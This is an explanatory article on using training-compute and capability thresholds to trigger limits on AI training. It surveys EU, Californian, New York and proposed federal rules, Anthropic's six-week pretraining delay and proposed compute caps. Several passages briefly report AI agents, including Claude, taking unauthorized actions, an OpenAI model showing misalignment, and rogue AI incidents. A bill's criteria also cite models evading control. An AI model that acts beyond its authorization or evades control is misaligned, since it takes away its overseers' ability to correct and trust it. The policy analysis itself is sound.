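# Compute thresholds and capability thresholds as triggers for limiting the training of new AI models

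## What a training trigger is and when it has to act

Compute thresholds and capability thresholds are levels at which a rule begins to apply to the developer of an AI model. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10^26, above which the rule covers a model. A capability threshold is a level of performance, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Since 2023, governments have used compute thresholds to decide which developers must report on their models and test them. By late 2026, leading developers and their critics were debating a stricter use, limiting the training of a more capable successor to a developer's current model until safety work has caught up. Such a limit needs a trigger, which is a threshold that brings the limit into force when crossed.

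The alternative to a trigger is to decide case by case. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, each halted some training over safety concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions". On this view, a developer should be able to tell beforehand whether a limit will apply, and an outsider should be able to check that it did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking however long is needed to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even under Toner's definition, someone must specify which models have to meet the standards, and that again calls for a trigger.

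### How developers train a model and count the work

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The pretraining loss is the average error on unseen text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the program rewards successful answers and actions. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully and honestly.

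Running the finished model is called inference. The model's parameters no longer change, but it can still do better by working longer and using more computation on each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that a growing share of progress comes from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as this one, although more computation in initial training still helps.

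Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip. An Nvidia A100 processor performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year at that speed to reach 10^26 FLOP.

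Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of its training text can estimate the pretraining total with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters.

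Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, FLOP. That is more than twice the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and about a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in California's law on frontier models.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act devote an annex to the calculation. In one example, reported by the trade site PPC Land, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the formula. Another example starts from the hardware and converts 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The second method matters for enforcement because a company that rents out the chips can count hours without knowing anything about the model.

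The formula leaves out everything after pretraining, and it is disputed whether a legal count should too. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking compute to performance deals with pretraining, and that other firms often fine-tune a finished model many times, so each new version would need a new count. A recital in the European Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Because of this difference in what is counted, two rules with the same compute threshold can cover different models.

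### The trigger and its consequence

A threshold determines when a rule applies, and Heim and Koessler treat what the rule requires as a separate choice, as they do the metric on which the threshold is set. The same threshold of 10^25 FLOP could require a developer to notify a regulator, run a set of tests, wait some weeks, or abandon the training run. Among other requirements, European law obliges developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, PPC Land reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a stricter requirement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation that would slow AI development by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" when safety and security have not improved to match.

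Heim and Koessler argue that a rule should impose burdensome and final requirements only if its metric tracks risk closely, and that cruder metrics should trigger light, provisional ones. They therefore use training compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and leave most decisions about safeguards to capability tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute and capability the same roles. A ban on training is about as burdensome as a requirement can be, so by this reasoning it should rest on the most exact metric there is, but the exact metrics become available late.

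A limit also needs a condition for ending it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that when Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job. Without such a condition, a limit on training lasts either for a fixed time, regardless of what the safety work has achieved, or for as long as whoever imposed it chooses.

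### The moments at which a trigger can act

Koessler and colleagues trace much of the risk to a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run and whether to release the resulting model. The run itself and the start of internal use by staff fall between those two decisions. The available measurements differ at each stage.

| Moment | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability |
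|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Estimate from the planned run | Forecast from earlier runs | Scores of earlier models only |
| During training | Running count | Direct measurement | Scores of unfinished versions |
| Before internal use | Final count | Final figure | Tests of the finished model |
| Before release | Final count | Final figure | Longer tests, also by outsiders |

Before training, there is no model to test, but there is a plan, usually a detailed one, because a leading run occupies tens of thousands of chips and the developer has good reason to budget for it. According to Heim and Koessler, one of the main advantages of compute is that the developer can estimate it in advance and put precautions in place, such as protection against theft, before the run begins.

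The developer can measure the loss directly and test intermediate versions only once training is under way, because until then there is no model to observe. These tests tend to understate the final model's capabilities, since the intermediate versions have yet to go through some or all of their reinforcement learning (RL). Both of the summer's stoppages happened at this stage. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, reported in August that OpenAI's largest RL run was on hold while the company studied what its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, on unreleased models for several weeks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that it did so after its agents had taken unauthorized actions.

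A developer can use a new model internally for AI research, including research towards its successor, long before any customer sees it. Kaplan's essay included figures for three unreleased Anthropic models. The newest, from November 2026, was the strongest the company was using internally. It scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks, against 179.4 for the best model on sale, according to a Chinese news report on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A trigger that applied only at release would not have covered whatever that model contributed to research before then.

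Amodei proposes a waiting period at this point, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the version that Anthropic has adopted for itself as an experiment, which sets a 14-day period for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". The company may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Both versions use a capability trigger, but neither quoted phrase gives a numerical threshold for it.

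Evidence about a model is most complete at release, but that is too late to limit its training. The developer has already used the compute, and the parameters are on its servers, where staff can use them and intruders can try to steal them. A limit on training a successor has to be decided before the run begins. At that point, planned compute is the only figure for the new model itself, and everything else is either a forecast or a measurement of its predecessor. A capability trigger can still work then if the rule makes the latest model's test results the condition for starting the next one, but this relies on an assumption about how large the next step in capability will be.

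### Stopping a harmless model and missing a dangerous one

Any trigger can stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Heim and Koessler call a threshold overinclusive when it is so low that it catches harmless models, and underinclusive when it is so high that it misses dangerous ones. For example, a training limit at 10^25 FLOP would needlessly block the model of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP if that model is harmless, while a limit at 10^26 would allow it even if it is dangerous.

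Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a metric that tracks risk more closely than compute does. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these three links is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

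The harm from a false alarm depends on what the trigger sets off. A reporting rule only adds some paperwork, so legislators can set the threshold low. A mistaken ban means that nobody gets to use the model, and perhaps that a lead is lost. Amodei writes that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Heim and Koessler conclude that stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds, other things being equal. Other things may well not be equal for a limit on successor models, since a higher threshold lets through more of the models the limit is meant to catch.

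The right balance depends on which mistake one fears more. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) gives priority in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to preventing dangerous systems until developers know with high confidence how to build them safely. Someone who holds Lifland's view will accept many more false alarms.

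### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic, a leading developer, had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted the time mainly to better protect the model's parameters against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei added that no incident, and no credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

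The announcement mentions no measured threshold that triggered the delay, such as an amount of compute, a loss or a test score, and it does not define the higher standard in terms that an outsider could check. Anthropic judged its safeguards insufficient for the model it was about to train, and waited. In the same essay, Amodei recommends a law based on capability thresholds, so Anthropic's practice in November was looser than the rule its chief executive wants for the industry.

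Without a trigger, the delay is hard for outsiders to assess. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and chips for their later training, as it might have done anyway. The announcement doesn't rule this out, but another reader replied that faking a delay after such a public statement would be risky because an insider would probably expose it.

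Opinions also differ on how much a six-week delay matters. Amodei calls it "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland's group used their model of AI progress to estimate that it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. The two judgments concern different things. Six weeks is a long time to hold back a pretraining run when competitors are a few months behind, but Anthropic's research continued throughout, and in the group's model the arrival of dangerous capabilities depends mostly on research. In the same model, the 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it with every new AI system.

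## The thresholds in force and the bills before Congress

Unlike Anthropic's announcement, the laws on frontier AI state their thresholds in numbers, but no threshold in force in December 2026 limits training. A developer that crosses one in the European Union or California may start its next training run on schedule, provided it gives the authorities information and, in the European Union, tests and secures the model. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's. Powers to stop a training run appear only in bills, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Californian bill from December 2026, and the far more sweeping Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

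The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces the first compute threshold to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under the order, companies had to tell the federal government when they were training or planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's parameters and hand over the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use its 10^26 threshold.

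### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and places it on the European market. A model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as evidence of these capabilities. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can contest this presumption.

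When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has met or will meet the threshold, it may argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. Such arguments should become easier to make as the leading models grow, because the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones. The provider of a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case when the strongest rival models have used ten times as much compute.

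The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or the cost, time and energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks, along with the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
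- the model's reach in the market, which the annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

A very capable model trained with little compute can therefore come under the same duties as one trained with far more. But the Commission needs evidence about the model to designate it, and most of the evidence on this list exists only after training.

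Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so they can be lower than the European count, which includes more of the compute used to develop a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10^24 for generating synthetic text and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone is below the European threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it.

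The Commission's guidelines treat a model as the same model if its original provider keeps developing it after the large pretraining run. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold instead. A company that fine-tunes a model using a hundredth of the original training compute therefore takes on no new duties as a provider, however much the fine-tuning adds to the model's capabilities.

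Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for such changes.

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a provider and request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The last three keep a model off the market, but the Act contains no explicit power to forbid a training run.

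### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

*SB 1047*, a California bill that never became law, came closer to regulating training itself. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so they could know in advance whether the bill applied. If a company fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model. With less fine-tuning, it counted only as a "derivative" of the original. The fine-tuning cut-off was 30 percent of the main threshold, close to the third used in the European guidelines, but it was a fixed number rather than one that grows with the original model's training compute.

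Before training a covered model under SB 1047, a developer would have needed protection against theft, a written safety protocol, and the ability to shut the model down completely, including any training still under way. A developer that failed to meet these conditions could not lawfully have started training, though the bill did not cap the size of a model. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation.

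Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes his complaint that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that focusing on the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

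He thought the threshold was both overinclusive and underinclusive, in Heim and Koessler's terms. His argument about where a model is used is weaker against a limit on training, because a model that does not exist yet is not in use anywhere. His argument about small models applies to any rule based on compute alone.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. Its principle was "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that he had drawn on the report to expand another bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

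SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained or started to train such a model, according to the National Law Review. The most demanding duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

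Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state government summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. The law imposes fines of up to $1 million per violation but gives the state no power to stop training or release.

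The revenue test exempts small companies from publishing a framework, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing counts as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to publish a framework.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, lawmakers removed this power to meet opponents' concerns and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the Legislature. The department must consider, among other things, how early a developer can know that the law applies to it and whether outsiders can verify this. These are two of the qualities Adler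 wanted from a pacing rule. Any change still requires a new act of the Legislature, so the threshold can lag behind the technology by a year or more.

Soon after Newsom signed the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. It expected other leading laboratories to cross the threshold soon. It also noted that the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models. They would probably fall below the European threshold too. They built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula for pretraining, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

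A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the design choices facing California. The report argues that the state's early choices will shape how it manages these risks for years. It also argues that SB 53 is valuable mainly for the evidence it produces for later policy, and that California will still have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. SB 53 was not designed to slow a developer whose current model is helping to build the next one.

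California added to its rules in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on independent auditors of AI. After a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, he also ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

In early December, California lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside AI companies. The bill would also let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026) adds that the bill would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

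### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

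Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would burden large-scale models "without adequate specificity".

The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It keeps the 10^26 threshold, drops the cost test and the ban on release, and adds a revenue test to determine who counts as a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the core transparency requirements remain largely intact. The act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York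 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company based elsewhere cannot avoid it by training outside the state. Unlike the Californian law, it gives New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to make and enforce rules under the act.

Illinois has passed a similar law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with those of California and New York. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Lawmakers in California and New York first considered bills that could have kept a dangerous model from release, but the laws they ended up with require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

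### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combines similar duties with a power to suspend development. Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the bill, as Obernolte's office announced on 23 July 2026 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

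The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It divides their developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model they release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed outside organization to continuously assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

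The bill lets companies choose their own capability thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the government sets for their frameworks. Each framework must identify thresholds for judging whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer must review the results to decide whether to release the model and whether to use it internally. The bill does not require a decision about whether to train a successor. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would presumably leave fewer of these choices to each company.

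The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. But if such advances made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold and include it. The European Commission, by contrast, can lower its own threshold.

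Section 8 of the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce power over training. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". In outline, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

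A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Unlike a fixed waiting period, each order would have to include criteria for lifting it. The developer could request a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would also cover any later model trained "in substantial part" on the outputs, parameters or internal representations of the model it names. If a developer used the named model to generate the training data for a new one, the order would cover the new model too, whatever its size.

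The bill is less clear about how early an order could stop a training run that does not build on a suspended model. It refers to suspending "development", but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a narrow reading, a model whose training has so far used 4 × 10^25 operations is not yet a frontier model, so an order could not stop the run.

The 10^26 threshold determines which developers the Secretary can act against, but the trigger for a suspension is an official's finding about risk. A developer can calculate beforehand whether it will cross a compute threshold, but not whether it will receive a suspension order. Orders could be more predictable if the Secretary published methods that bear on the finding, because the Commerce Department would have to apply them in a written technical assessment before a final order. Those methods could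 include capability thresholds, but the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over 10^25

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and about as large as the FRONTIER Act requires. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order.

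Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act but credits it with ways of handling the risks of automated AI research. The draft also differs greatly from the capability-based law that Amodei recommended the following month, which would cover training as well as release.

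The draft drew a different objection from David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had appointed as an AI adviser. The draft classes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups.

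The cost of compute partly supports this. At the rate in the European Commission's H100 example, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million.

A low threshold hurts start-ups only if it triggers heavy duties. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, and a bill with a 10^25 threshold could do the same. The European Act has no revenue test for systemic-risk models.

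Responding to critics, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft's language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised a revision, Hashim reports. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. Neither statement answers Sacks's question about where the compute threshold should be.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main threshold | What follows | Power over training | Who can change the threshold |
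|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for biology | Reports to the government | None | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25, rebuttable; designation on other grounds | Evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | No explicit power to stop a run | Commission, up or down |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, limits on release | Conditions before training | State agency, from 2027 |
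| SB 53 (California) | In force | 10^26; $500 million revenue for large developers | Published frameworks, incident reports | None | Legislature, after yearly advice |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | 10^26; revenue test for large developers | Much as in SB 53 | None | Legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House | 10^26; revenue and spending tiers | Reports, audits, outside assessment | Emergency suspension on a finding of risk | Under Secretary, upwards only; otherwise Congress |
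| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | 10^25, as reported | Outside evaluation; court orders against release or use | None reported | Congress |

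## The case for triggering on training compute

Every rule in the table above sets its main threshold in training compute, although legislators could have used a model's cost, number of users or test results. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a trigger for reporting and testing duties. Other researchers have since relied on many of the same properties of compute to propose a cap, a threshold above which nobody may train a model. Such a cap would depend on compute much more heavily than a first filter does.

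### Six useful properties

Heim and Koessler list six properties that make compute useful to a regulator. The most important, and in their view perhaps the most controversial, is that compute is linked, though imperfectly, to risk. This link rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and loss. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its failures matter more because more people depend on it. But individual skills improve less regularly than loss. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly while loss fell smoothly.

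Newer evidence supports the link for the strongest models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, higher training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of the differences in performance. The link is much weaker among smaller models, and some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. That gap is far larger than the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds. Compute is therefore useful for identifying the leading models but not for ranking the rest. The paper does not cover models released after March 2025, and a high score on MMLU-Pro does not show that a model has dangerous skills.

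Compute is also easy to count, and the unit of measurement stays the same over time, while a benchmark can go out of date within a few years, once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it from chip rental records, whereas checking a test result may require access to the model itself.

Compute thresholds are also hard to avoid without sacrificing capability. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, which will usually be less dangerous. By contrast, a developer might be able to change a model's score on a particular benchmark without much affecting what the model can do. Better algorithms do let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion.

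Finally, compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They assume cheaper chips and higher utilization than the estimate given earlier, which was twice as high. The exemption for small companies weakens as computing gets cheaper. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $7 million after seven years.

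Supporters of compute thresholds also argue that doing without them would be expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written soon after the veto of SB 1047, considers a rule that would instead require every new model to be tested for dangerous capabilities. Start-ups would have to pay for slow, expensive tests, and most of the thousands of tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Other simple measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

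### The limit that Heim and Koessler set

All six properties support using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, with most safeguards depending on the results of capability tests. A few precautions can start as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to assess more closely, without prejudging the result. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess the risks they pose.

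Heim and Koessler allow one exception, which is that compute alone can justify stricter measures if the threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. Their example is requiring large cloud providers to verify who their customers are, which is still much less strict than forbidding a training run.

### Proposals for a cap

In November 2023, weeks after President Biden's executive order set the first compute threshold in American policy, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

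The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, has produced a much more detailed draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The draft divides training into tiers:

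| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The cap is a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the Californian one. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but could not improve them with much more training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described even a filter between 10^24 and 10^25 as "a very cautious approach".

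The threshold is low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they chose compute because no one can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

Other proposals set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found four with a strict cap on total training compute: MIRI's at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. Compute is easy to count, but that does not help anyone decide where to set the cap.

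### Why a cap brings research restrictions with it

A cap on compute limits capability only while training methods stay much the same. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose models, on spreading training across many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. It would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

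Such a ban would be much harder to verify than the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new algorithms used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure of a result need more chips, which are easier for inspectors to notice. It would also help inspectors that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Scher lists 28 measures for watching these people and their employers, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors and automated review of code, and says some are not ready for use.

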